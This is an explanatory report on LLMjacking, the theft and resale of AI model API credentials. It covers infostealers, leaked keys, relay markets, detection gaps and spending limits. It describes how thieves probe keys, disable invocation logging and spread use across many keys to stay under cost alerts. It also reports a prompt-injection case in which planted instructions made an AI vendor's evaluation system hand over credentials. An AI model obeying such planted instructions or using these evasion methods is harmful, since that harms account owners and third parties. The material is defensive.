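# Governing access to AI model APIs when stolen credentials are hard to detect locally

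## How are credentials for AI models stolen, and what are they used for?

An application programming interface, or API, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their AI models through APIs. A customer's software sends text to the company's servers and receives the model's answer. Each request includes a credential, a secret string that entitles the software to an answer. Anyone who copies the string can also send requests, and the company will charge the customer for them.

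A model provider is a company that runs a model and answers these requests, directly or through a cloud platform. When a thief uses a copied credential, the provider receives all of the thief's requests, while the customer's own machines may receive none. The provider is therefore the obvious party to look for misuse. It is harder to decide how closely the provider should look, because monitoring reduces honest customers' privacy, blocks some of them by mistake, and gives a few companies a large say in who may use the strongest models.

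In May 2024, researchers at the cloud security firm Sysdig named the theft LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model), after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The term covers running AI models at someone else's expense, whether with stolen credentials or on hijacked servers. Nearly all public information about it comes from providers and security firms describing their own cases. They see different parts of the trade, and several of them sell products to counter it.

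### From request to bill

A firm might use software to summarise incoming customer emails. A developer there opens an account with a provider, generates an API key (a long string of characters) on the provider's website, and stores it where the software can read it. For each email, the software sends the provider a request containing a model name, the text to summarise and the key. The provider looks up the key, confirms that it is active, runs the model, returns the summary and charges the key's account.

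Providers meter this work in text tokens, chunks of text about a word long or shorter. They count the text tokens in the request and in the answer, and they ask more per text token for newer and more complex models. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds a detail that matters to thieves. Many providers set no ceiling on use, because a customer's needs are hard to predict and a sudden stop would interrupt its work. They add up what the account has consumed and send a bill at the end of the cycle. (Security firms often use "token" for the credential too, which is how Unit 42 comes to call the theft "token jacking".)

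Nothing in the key tells the provider who is asking. It tells the provider which account to charge.

### Kinds of credential

An API key is the simplest kind of credential. Unless the owner has restricted it, it works from any machine until somebody revokes it. Developers commonly leave API keys as plain text in configuration files.

People who use a model through a website rely on a session credential instead. After the user enters a password and completes any second factor, such as a code on a phone, the site gives the browser a cookie or a signed string. The browser sends it with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Some session credentials last a few minutes and others last months. According to Okta, which sells login and identity software, a thief who copies an unexpired credential can load it into another browser and bypass both the password and the second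 factor.

A stolen cloud login can give an attacker more access than a stolen API key. Many firms get their models through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud, where one login can control storage, computing and AI. Unit 42 warns that an attacker with a privileged login can create new API keys, enable models, lift billing limits and turn off alerts and logs. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, an overview written for Sysdig, reports that early intruders used whatever models they found in the victim's account, while later ones tried to enable additional models.

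The usual advice is to use short-lived access credentials. Under the OAuth 2.0 standard, a program proves its identity to an authorisation server and receives a credential that permits only certain actions and expires on a set schedule, often within an hour. A thief who copies it has little time to use it. But to get each new credential, the program needs a longer-lived client secret or "refresh" credential, which malware can also copy. Okta advises keeping the refresh credential in a system keychain or password manager.

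Nearly all of these are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them, without proof of ownership. They are convenient because a developer can use the same key on a laptop and a rented server, but a thief can also use it on their own server. The alternative is to tie the credential to hardware. Device-bound session credentials do this for browsers by cryptographically linking a session to one device, so a copy fails anywhere else. Chrome has supported them on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but every website must also build support on its own servers, and Okta considers adoption to be at an early stage.

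### Routes of theft

Thieves steal some credentials with infostealers, malware that copies the secrets saved on a computer, including session credentials, and sends them to its operator. Okta traced one infection, on a machine in Israel, to a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. Operators bundle the data from each machine into a "log" and sell the logs, often by subscription, to buyers whose software can find the AI accounts. Some newer infostealers also search for strings formatted like Anthropic or OpenAI keys and for the folders where AI tools keep their settings.

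Other thieves need no malware, because developers accidentally publish their keys in public code repositories, the install files of phone apps, software containers and websites. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French-speaking operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and scanned them for secrets of every kind. Such accidents are hard to undo because attackers can act quickly. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers found an exposed credential and put it to commercial use within minutes.

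Attackers can also steal a firm's keys through its suppliers, even if the firm guards them well. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and extorting its owners, took their targets' AI keys from the targets' software vendors. A Russian-speaking actor that Anthropic labels GTG-50020 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group) planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system, which made it hand over its credentials, including working keys for several providers. The actor then tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Unit 42 also describes poisoned code packages that, once installed, copy the credentials on a developer's machine and infect whatever the developer releases next.

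Some thieves pose as sellers of model access. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude, Anthropic's model, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also installed a program that stole customers' real Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the malicious program stayed on the victim's machine after the theft, so if someone noticed and reset the account, the program stole the new session too.

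Anthropic says that the keys in the ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases came from its customers' environments and that neither actor breached Anthropic's own systems. The company has an interest in saying so, but its account fits the other evidence, in which keys leak from developers' machines, their published code and their suppliers.

### A count from one batch of stolen data

Okta has published one of the few counts of how common AI credentials are in stolen data. On 2 August 2026, a Telegram channel released a batch of infostealer logs for free. The batch held 5,871 folders, one for each infected machine, from 162 countries. Okta searched them with its own text patterns and with TruffleHog, an open-source tool that finds leaked secrets. It counted the distinct session credentials for each service and checked which had not expired by the day of the release.

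| Service | Distinct session credentials | Unexpired on 2 August 2026 | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Notion | 90 | 79 | 86 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

The Anthropic row is the least ambiguous. About 7% of the machines held an Anthropic session credential, and about 29% of those credentials had not expired. The rows for Google, Microsoft and Amazon count general sign-on cookies, which also give access to email or shopping accounts. This weakens Okta's conclusion that most infected machines held AI-related credentials, because it holds only if Google's general cookies count as AI-related.

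OpenAI is missing from the table because it mostly uses another format, an encrypted string that a thief can replay without being able to read it. Okta found 2,937 login strings of that type, most of them OpenAI's, and another 555 signed strings that probably belonged to logins for AI services. It counted 1,843 signed and encrypted strings that had not yet expired. API keys were much rarer. Across all the machines, Okta found 24 that were still valid, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, and none for Anthropic. Infostealers that spread through pirated games presumably infect more households than software firms, which would partly explain why API keys were rarer.

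These numbers describe a single small batch that a criminal vendor gave away to attract paying subscribers. Whoever assembled it may have held back the best material or included only old material, and either would bias the count by an unknown amount. Okta also did not try logging in with the session credentials. Even those that had not expired may not have worked, because the employer may already have reset the account or may accept connections only from known addresses. The batch is good evidence that working AI credentials circulate for free, but it gives no basis for estimating how many exist.

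### The market for resold access

Relays meet much of the commercial demand for cheap model access. A relay, which Chinese-speaking developers call a transfer station, pools many accounts or keys and resells model access through one address. The buyer changes one setting so that their software contacts the relay instead of, say, Anthropic. The relay picks an account from its pool, forwards the request as its own, and returns the answer. Matt Lenhard's investigation for the site Vectoral, summarised in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026), found that most relays run on one-api or new-api. Both are open-source programs with a legitimate purpose, which is to spread requests across a set of credentials.

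*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the supply chain for these tokens. Merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, other services rent out foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and dealers supply payment cards. When a provider requires a face check and an identity document, agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the check in person. A relay operator between these suppliers and the customers takes payment through WeChat or Alipay and retires accounts before the provider flags them. Few participants run more than one or two parts of the chain, so when a provider shuts down one relay, its suppliers and customers remain, and Qian reports that a replacement can appear within hours.

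The buyers are mostly people who want a good model at a low price. Anthropic and other American providers do not serve mainland China, where Qian says the customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Qian also lists firms that build the access into their own products and small resellers who repackage it on shopping sites. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* says that a relay can hide a customer's identity from the provider and often accepts cryptocurrency. A few customers instead collect outputs for distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. Anthropic also reports that criminals buy stolen keys from brokers to run their attacks.

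Prices are very low. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%, commonly one yuan for a dollar's worth of text tokens. Poison Claude, an English-language relay that Okta examined, charges 5–15% of the official price. The lowest figure comes from extracts of Lenhard's article posted by skybrian, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*: one package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 2% of list price. (The extract converts this to roughly $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which would make the relay dearer than Anthropic itself. Dividing 425 by 3,333 gives a price of about 0.13 yuan for each dollar of usage.)

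Sellers can charge this little partly because a relay can send a request for an expensive model to a cheap one and relabel the answer. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, in which access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The relay also keeps a copy of every prompt and answer. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the profit comes from selling these logs, though Qian could not verify that operators do this systematically. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cautions that the ChinaTalk account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

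The size of the market is also unclear. The ten busiest relays in Lenhard's data drew a combined 3.6 million visits a month, but that doesn't show how many customers they had. Poison Claude's operators left a status page open to the public, and it listed 881 users, 872 of them active.

### Four sources of cheap accounts

Stolen credentials are only part of a relay's pool, and the rest differs from them in who bears the loss and who is to blame.

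Free credit is the most openly advertised source. Poison Claude says on its website that it pools accounts with a bonus, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and routes each request to one of them. Other operators register accounts in bulk for Anthropic's $5 trial credit or use the much larger grants that providers offer to start-ups. In these schemes, the provider or cloud company bears the cost, rather than an innocent account holder. Okta logged over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service's free trial, from just 251 network addresses. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* gives a start date of June 2023, but its *Inside the underground market for AI access* places all of the attempts within one month of 2026.

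In a shared subscription, one person buys a $200 monthly plan and splits it among several strangers. With heavy use, the plan costs far less than paying per token for the same work. This breaks the provider's terms, but the provider has been paid and the account holder has agreed to the sharing.

When someone buys AI access with a stolen payment card, the loss falls on a cardholder who may never have heard of the AI company. In a variant, the buyer uses a genuine card and later disputes the charge. The victim is an existing customer only when an API key or session credential is stolen, and that customer's own work runs through the same account.

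Nobody has measured how much of the access that relays resell comes from stolen credentials. Unit 42 reasons that a relay cannot profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount, so many operators turn to stolen credentials. A relay does need access below full price to profit this way, but free credit and split subscriptions also supply it. Qian writes mostly about those milder tactics and says that the share of stolen cards is hard to verify. The two accounts may differ because incident responders hear from firms that have lost a key, while Qian drew on public discussion and informal conversations with people around the trade. Anthropic, which sees the requests themselves, writes that compromised access has increasingly supplied fraudulent resellers.

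Requests of all these kinds reach the provider mixed together, because the relay's software spreads them across its whole pool of credentials. The provider may receive a request on a farmed trial account, then one on a key copied from a hospital's phone app, then one on somebody's shared subscription. The person behind any of them may be a student doing homework or an extortionist, but every request carries a valid credential and comes from the relay's network address. The provider would like to treat these accounts differently, because closing a farmed account hurts no honest customer, while revoking a stolen key also stops the owner's software. The firm in the earlier example, for instance, cannot summarise its emails until a developer installs a new key. One criminal vendor told Okta that a "created" account was worth more than a hacked one because a hacked account was likelier to be shut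 down. The vendor had a record of swindling customers, but the reasoning is plausible, since a hacked account has an owner who may complain.

### What thieves do with the access

An early court case over stolen credentials involved AI-generated images. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that in late July 2024, Microsoft discovered a group using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling access to OpenAI's models. The group had scraped the keys from public websites. The court documents also mention stolen credentials for Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. When the court unsealed the complaint in January 2025,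 Microsoft announced in Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that it had revoked the group's access and obtained an order to seize a website central to the operation.

By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into "creators" who wrote the tools, "providers" who adapted and supplied them, often in priced tiers, and users who made the content. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, and four of the seven end users made material that included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The other three gained access unlawfully but do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.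 The complaint also alleges that some of the group's software reached several other companies' AI services, and that one defendant had what appear to be stolen Google keys. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and Microsoft has an interest in presenting the operation as serious. Morin dates the proof that LLMjacking had become a commercial business to early 2026, when researchers described a marketplace selling hijacked access over Telegram and Discord. By Microsoft's account, people were selling tiered access to stolen Azure accounts more than a year earlier.

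Anthropic's 2026 cases involve a different class of user, people who break into computer systems and want a model to help. Anthropic names three gains for anyone who obtains an AI credential: loot, compute and cover. Loot is the key's resale value, and compute means that the thief's work runs on the victim's account. The ShinyHunters affiliates moved their attack work onto victims' keys once they had them, and used one key for roughly three weeks. During that time they compromised a French retail chain and probed an identity platform. Anthropic mentions no connection between either target and the key. GTG-50020 likewise switched to its victim's keys, and used them against that victim and others.

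The owner's bill, which came to nearly a million dollars for one organisation, is therefore only part of the harm. Stolen credentials are also used to harm people who never held them and cannot revoke them. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, some of which showed users' political opinions. Anthropic selected its cases as the most notable it had found, so they show how much someone can do with a stolen key but are weak evidence of what the typical buyer does with one.

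Of the benefits a stolen credential gives a thief, cover complicates a response the most. The provider's records attribute the thief's activity to the credential's owner, so an investigator who starts from the account first finds the wrong person. The hacktivist GTG-50029 exploited this deliberately, with software that searched public containers for keys, tested them, and rotated requests among the working ones so that the campaign's traffic blended in with the ordinary traffic of the keys' paying owners.

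## Why do the owner's own systems notice so little?

A thief can copy a key, test it and use it for weeks without touching anything the owner monitors. A careful thief leaves few local signals, meaning evidence of theft on the owner's own machines, network, logs or bills. The owner may therefore miss the theft, even though only the owner knows which requests it meant to send.

### Copying and testing the key

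Suppose a developer at the firm that summarises its customers' emails uploads the API key to a public code repository by mistake. A thief can copy the key while the firm still has it, so the firm's software goes on summarising emails and nobody has a reason to look. If the key leaks from a supplier, the copying happens on the supplier's computers and the firm has even less evidence of the theft. The theft leaves something for antivirus software to find only when malware copies the key from one of the firm's own machines.

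The firm has little time to correct the mistake. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment by Entro, a company that sells monitoring for machine credentials. Entro's researchers posted working Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, and recorded every attempt to use them. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. Cabra does not say how many keys they posted. Entro profits from alarm about leaked keys, but Unit 42 has also seen exposed credentials in commercial use within minutes.

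Thieves usually test a key before they use it, and the tests cost too little to show up on a bill. In the attack that gave LLMjacking its name, Sysdig recorded a request to Claude on Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts AI models, with the maximum answer length set to -1. Bedrock returned an error about the length without running the model. The thief could then tell that the key had access to Claude, because a key without access would have returned "access denied" instead.

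The intruders Entro observed were also discreet. One looked up how much the account had been spending, and another asked nine times in a row which models the account could use. None ran the standard command for checking whose key it is. According to Cabra, attackers avoid that command because they know defenders watch for it.

An AWS customer could still catch a thief at this point, because the CloudTrail audit log records such calls and the network addresses they came from. But someone has to read the log and recognise a few odd entries among the ordinary ones. A firm that buys its key directly from a model provider doesn't have CloudTrail and depends on whatever usage records the provider offers.

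### Using it from somewhere else

The thief loads the stolen key into a program on a rented server, and the program sends requests directly to the provider. None of this traffic crosses the firm's network, so the firm's firewall and intrusion alarms cannot inspect it.

A thief who copies a session credential also skips login, which is when websites tend to warn the account holder of an intruder, for example by emailing them about a new device.

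Cloud customers can keep a full record of the prompts and answers that pass through their accounts, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says that Bedrock's logging of model calls is off by default. When a customer turns it on, it covers only calls to one of Bedrock's endpoints and misses those sent to another, named bedrock-mantle. CloudTrail lists calls and the models they went to, but leaves out the prompts and answers. The full log includes the text but has no field for the caller's network address. It records the identity attached to the key, so a thief's calls appear under the owner's identity. An analyst who wants to know what a stranger asked, and from where, has to match entries in the two logs.

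Thieves know to check whether the full log is on, as the attackers did in Sysdig's first case. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes this check as a routine step between validating a key and running up the bill. The developers of OAI Reverse Proxy, the relay software that the attackers in Sysdig's case apparently used, say it will not use an AWS key with logging enabled, and give "privacy" as the reason. By the time Sysdig published *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), some attackers were switching the log off.

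Other thieves never checked whether logging was on, so Sysdig could read their prompts. About 95% of what it read was role-play. The figure covers only thieves who didn't check, and more careful thieves may have wanted the models for something else.

### A late bill

Stolen usage eventually shows up on the owner's bill, but it can take a while. AWS's alarm for unusual spending, Cost Anomaly Detection, runs about three times a day on billing data that may be a day old, and AWS warns that detection can take up to 24 hours. Promotional credit can add to the delay, because the thief uses it up before the owner owes anything.

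The warning may also go to the wrong person. AWS's *New Cost Explorer users now get Cost Anomaly Detection by default* (2023) describes settings that send the alarm as a daily email to the account's primary address. In many firms that address belongs to whoever opened the account or to someone in finance. That person can see that spending has risen but can't tell whether a thief or a new project caused it.

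Until recently, the alarm also did not cover Claude, one of the models that thieves most want, because AWS bills it as a third-party product sold through its marketplace. Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026), from a company that sells cost-management software, describes a customer who set up the alarm before experimenting with Claude on Bedrock in April 2026. Thirty days later, the customer received a bill for $30,141 without any warning. The customer's own experiments ran up that bill, but the alarm would have missed a thief's use of Claude in the same way. Since 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) has included third-party models on Bedrock in the alarm, with no setup required.

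Alerts can work despite the delay. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a man who paid AWS about $2 a month, mostly for email, and woke to a $730 bill run up in two or three hours. He had turned on cost alerts, which Dark Reading says are off by default. AWS's default alarm applies only to accounts that opened its cost-tracking tool after March 2023. He shut the account almost immediately, but charges that AWS had not yet reported brought the total for about half a day to between $10,000 and $20,000. AWS later covered the cost.

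### Spreading the theft over many keys

A relay can avoid such a jump by taking a little from each of many accounts. According to Dark Reading, this is why relay operators collect dozens or hundreds of credentials and spread their customers' requests across them. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) recorded one relay with 55 API keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. If that relay split its requests evenly, each key would carry less than 2% of them.

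Suppose the 55 keys belong to 55 firms, each of which normally spends $1,000 a day on AI models, with a standard deviation of $150. Each firm has an alert for any day on which it spends $1,450 or more, three standard deviations above normal. A thief who took $10,000 of model use a day from one firm would set off its alert at once. If the thief spread the same use evenly over the 55 keys, each firm's spending on a typical day would rise by about $182 to $1,182, well short of the alert threshold.

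The alert goes off when the firm's own spending is at least $268 above normal, because the thief's $182 then brings the day's total to the $1,450 threshold. If daily spending follows a bell curve, this happens on about 3.7% of days, so the firm waits 27 days on average for its first alert. By then it has paid about $4,900 for the thief's usage. Without a thief, it would get a false alert about once in two years.

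The size of the pool makes a large difference. These are the results for the same $10,000 a day spread over other numbers of keys:

| Keys in the pool | Extra cost per firm per day | Chance of an alert on a given day | Average wait for a firm's first alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | over 99.9% | 1 day |
| 22 | $455 | 51% | 2 days |
| 30 | $333 | 22% | 5 days |
| 55 | $182 | 3.7% | 27 days |
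| 100 | $100 | 1.0% | 102 days |
| 200 | $50 | 0.4% | 261 days |

If the thief uses $10,000 a day across 22 keys or fewer, each key's share is more than $450, enough to set off the alert on an average day. With 55 keys, the thief would have to use $24,750 a day to do that. At $10,000 a day, about two of the 55 firms should still get an alert on any given day, but each sees only one expensive day on its own account. If one investigates and revokes its key, the relay still has 54, and the daily cost to each of the other firms rises from $182 to $185.

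The example assumes that the firms are all alike. An extra $182 would stand out to a firm that normally spends $50 a day. A thief can allow for this by checking an account's spending first, as one of Entro's visitors did, though Cabra thinks that thief was gauging the account's value. The example also assumes that normal spending is stable and well known. Real spending is more erratic, so firms set looser alerts, and software that keeps updating its baseline may come to treat a steady theft as normal spending.

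AWS's own default is looser, sending an alert only if the excess is above both $100 and 40% of expected spending. The thief's $182 passes the first test but fails the second, because it is only 18% of $1,000. The default would catch this theft only if the firm's expected spending were below about $455 a day.

A monthly budget does a little better. *AWS Cost Management*, a guide on Amazon's question-and-answer site AWS re:Post, suggests warnings at 80%, 90% and 100% of the budget. If a firm that normally spends $30,000 in a 30-day month sets its budget at $36,000, the theft brings the month's total to about $35,500. That is within budget, but it triggers the 90% warning on day 28, which normal spending would not. The firm finds out after four weeks, about as long as the daily alert takes on average.

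Better statistics would shorten the wait. A cumulative-sum test adds up the daily excesses, less a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, so several slightly high days count together. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, from the statistical software maker JMP, compares this test with the three-standard-deviation rule on a steady rise of one standard deviation. The rule needs about 44 readings to detect the rise, and the cumulative sum needs about ten. The thief's $182 is 1.2 standard deviations, so the cumulative sum should detect it in fewer than ten days. It would flag an 18% growth in customer emails just as quickly, and the firm would still have to work out which had happened.

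Real relays may not spread the load this evenly. Sysdig captured the statistics of a different relay, which had run for four and a half days. Sysdig estimated that the relay's customers had used almost $50,000 worth of models, or nearly $11,000 a day, close to the sum in the example. When Sysdig looked, the relay held 36 keys, only one of them for AWS. Claude 3 Opus, which the relay reached through AWS, accounted for about $39,000 of the total. If that one key carried all the Opus use, its owner was losing about $8,500 a day, while the owners of most of the other 35 lost very little. The relay may have used up and discarded other AWS keys earlier, and the estimate depends on a guess about the mix of prompts and answers. Still, customers ask for particular models, so the load falls on the keys that can reach them.

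### Two thefts that lasted for weeks

In one of Anthropic's cases, GTG-50029, a hacktivist who attacked European political parties, kept going for a month by rotating among stolen keys, so each owner's account carried only part of the work. In that time the hacktivist pursued 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them. The hacktivist also built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of stolen data, which let anyone look up by name people linked to the targeted political movement.

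Some of the key owners may have noticed during the month and revoked their keys while the program carried on with the rest. Anthropic doesn't say how many keys there were, what each owner paid, or whether any of them complained, so we can't conclude that none of them noticed.

The ShinyHunters case, which Anthropic labels GTG-50014, is better evidence because the attackers used one key for about three weeks. The owner evidently didn't revoke it in that time, so they either didn't notice or didn't act. The key came from a software vendor, so the owner's own computers may have held no trace of the copying. Besides attacking other organisations, one of the attackers used the key to develop a website for selling stolen payment-card records. Anyone who saw only the volume of requests could have mistaken this for ordinary programming.

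Neither case proves that the owner could not have noticed the misuse. Anthropic gives no spending figures for the three-week key, and a large customer might not notice spending that would alarm a small one. Anthropic received every request and does not say on which day it recognised the thief.

### Why calls to a model look ordinary on a network

The people who guard the networks that the thieves attack may also notice little. An intruder's tools may call a model from inside a victim's network, for instance to have it write the next piece of code, but the connection goes to the provider's well-known address and encryption hides its contents. An employee's coding assistant makes the same kind of connection all day.

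Researchers have built malware that uses AI services to avoid detection. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes two demonstrations by others. HYAS Labs made a keystroke recorder that requests its recording code from OpenAI's API after it is installed and runs the code in memory, without writing it to a file that antivirus software could scan. RatGPT, an academic prototype, passes an attacker's commands to infected machines through requests to a public chatbot that look like legitimate use.

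Security specialists call it "living off the land" when attackers use tools that the victim already trusts. Oesch and colleagues point out that malware that depends on a remote model has a weakness, because the defender can block the model's address. That is easy for an organisation that doesn't use AI, but a firm whose own software depends on the same provider would block its own work as well. Such a firm could instead allow only certain machines to connect, so that a call from an unexpected machine would be a useful warning.

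Blocking relays by address is hard because a list of bad addresses soon goes out of date. Sysdig found that many operators hide their servers behind temporary web addresses made of random words, which a free Cloudflare service generates without registration.

### What the owner can catch

Local monitoring is still useful because many thieves are greedy or clumsy. A sudden spike in usage is the easiest sign to notice. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Morin said that a thief who used two billion text tokens a day might cause a visible spike, while one who kept the volume down "might fly under the radar". Spikes can also be brief. In July 2024, Sysdig counted 61,000 requests in three hours on stolen credentials it was monitoring, and a billing alarm that runs a day behind would have reported them long after they stopped.

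Cloud customers can also watch for behaviour that is unusual for the owner, such as calls from a new place or to a model the firm has never used. AWS's general alarms for stolen credentials are based on who made a call, from where, and which command it was. A newer service, described in AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, compares model calls with the past pattern of each identity or account. It became generally available on 14 July 2026, according to Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy that tried it, and customers have to enable it. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, the alarm for heavy use is triggered only when an identity consumes more text tokens than normal and something else is unusual at the same time. The second condition presumably reduces false alarms for busy customers, but it also means the alarm can miss a thief who calls the owner's usual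 model from an unremarkable address.

Other rules detect the thief's preparations. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, notes that attackers sometimes ask AWS to raise an account's limits, and a firm can set an alarm for such requests. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a ready-made rule from a security software company, detects when someone turns off the full log, as a thief might do to hide the prompts. CloudTrail keeps running and records this in a conspicuous entry, but the firm then has to check whether one of its own administrators made the change.

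Overly specific detection rules are easy to evade. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* alerts when a long-lived key lists the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. Entro's visitor checked for models with a different command, which the rule doesn't cover. A thief could also avoid the alert by waiting more than 15 minutes before calling a model.

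Decoy keys avoid this problem because they have no legitimate use. The owner leaves one where a thief would look, and any attempt to use it is a sign that somebody has been there. Entro's experiment in effect tested decoys, and it suggests that one in a public place can give a warning within minutes. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, calculate the odds of detection when decoys are placed among the credentials of an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf. If an attacker tricks the agent into revealing one credential, chosen at random from *m* real ones and *k* decoys, the chance of catching the attack is *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*), where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a revealed decoy. With four real keys, twelve decoys and a perfect detector, the chance is 75%.

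The formula may understate the value of decoys against ordinary thieves. Infostealers take every key they find, and Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates tested everything they collected. Someone who tests all sixteen keys is certain to use a decoy. But Chauhan and Revankar warn that the chance of detection can fall sharply if the attacker can tell which keys are real, for instance from a label that links one to a working service. Someone must also see the attempt. CloudTrail can record the use of an AWS decoy, but if the decoy is a made-up string in the format of a model provider's key, the provider rejects it and the owner never learns of the attempt.

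Owners can also search public sources for their own keys, and Sysdig recommends GitHub's secret scanning and TruffleHog for this. Thieves can use the same tools and may find a key first. The French-speaking operator who searched 1.8 million phone apps also used TruffleHog. Searching criminal dumps finds a key even later, after the thief has passed it on. Okta could search its batch of stolen logs only because a seller gave them away, and a key that a broker sells privately may never appear in such a batch.

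These methods find almost no sign of a thief who has a supplier's copy of the key, uses the owner's usual model and takes little. The owner could still compare its own count of requests with the provider's. The email firm knows how many emails it summarised yesterday, so it can work out how many requests it should have sent. If the provider charged for 18% more, someone else is using the key, however thinly the thief has spread the requests. The comparison works only if every program that shares the key keeps a count and the provider reports use in enough detail, ideally key by key. It does not work for a session credential, because people who type questions into a website don't count them.

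## Which limits reduce the damage before anyone notices the theft?

A firm can limit in advance how much a thief could take, even if it might not notice the theft for weeks. It can cap its account's spending, restrict what each key can access, and replace its keys so often that a stolen copy soon stops working.

### A ceiling on the loss

A thief with a working credential can't send requests faster than the provider accepts them or spend past a hard cap on the account, and has to stop when the credential expires or someone revokes it. The loss therefore has an upper bound:

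loss ≤ min(*C*, *r* × *p* × *t*)

Here *C* is the spending cap, *r* is the amount of use the provider allows per hour, *p* is the price per unit of use, and *t* is the number of hours until the credential stops working. The thief chooses the model, so *p* is the price of the most expensive one the credential can access. If the cap resets daily, *C* counts once for each day of the theft.

Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published a report on LLMjacking on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes an attack in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with charges of nearly $1 million. The charges averaged about $2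 a call and roughly $125,000 an hour, or $2,100 a minute. The stolen keys supplied Jet Night, a relay that sells "unlimited" use for about $60 a month.

Suppose the same thief gets a key from the firm that summarises its customers' emails. The firm spends $1,000 a day on about 24,000 emails, or roughly four cents each. The table shows the most the thief could take in eight hours under different limits, at Jet Night's pace and price per call.

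| Limits in force | Largest loss in eight hours |
|---|---|
| None | about $1,000,000 |
| Key expires after one hour | $125,000 |
| 2,000 calls an hour | $32,000 |
| $5,000 daily spending cap | $5,000 |
| 2,000 calls an hour, and key expires after one hour | $4,000 |
| All three | $4,000 |

The thief would reach the $5,000 cap in less than two and a half minutes. The firm's own spending also counts towards the cap, so the thief's share would be a little smaller. A theft that ran past midnight could use up two days' caps.

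Expiry is the best of the three limits against a slow thief, though it looks weak in this table because the thief is fast. The relay with 55 keys took only $182 a day from each firm, or 91 calls at $2 each. That is far below the daily cap, and neither the cap nor the rate limit would ever stop it. A key that expired after an hour would limit the loss to about $8 per firm, unless the thief could get a new key.

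### Spending and rate caps

Unit 42 found that many providers set no ceiling on use, but Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes tiers that cap each organisation's request rate and spend. An organisation moves up a tier automatically as its use grows, so the amount a thief could take also grows, even if nobody at the firm chooses a higher limit.

A customer can choose a lower monthly spending limit. Once spending reaches it, Anthropic refuses further requests and tells the customer when access will resume. Customers can also divide an account into workspaces, such as one per project, and set a limit on each. Anthropic applies the whole organisation's limit to any workspace without its own. With Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*, an administrator can set a limit for each member of a Claude Enterprise account.

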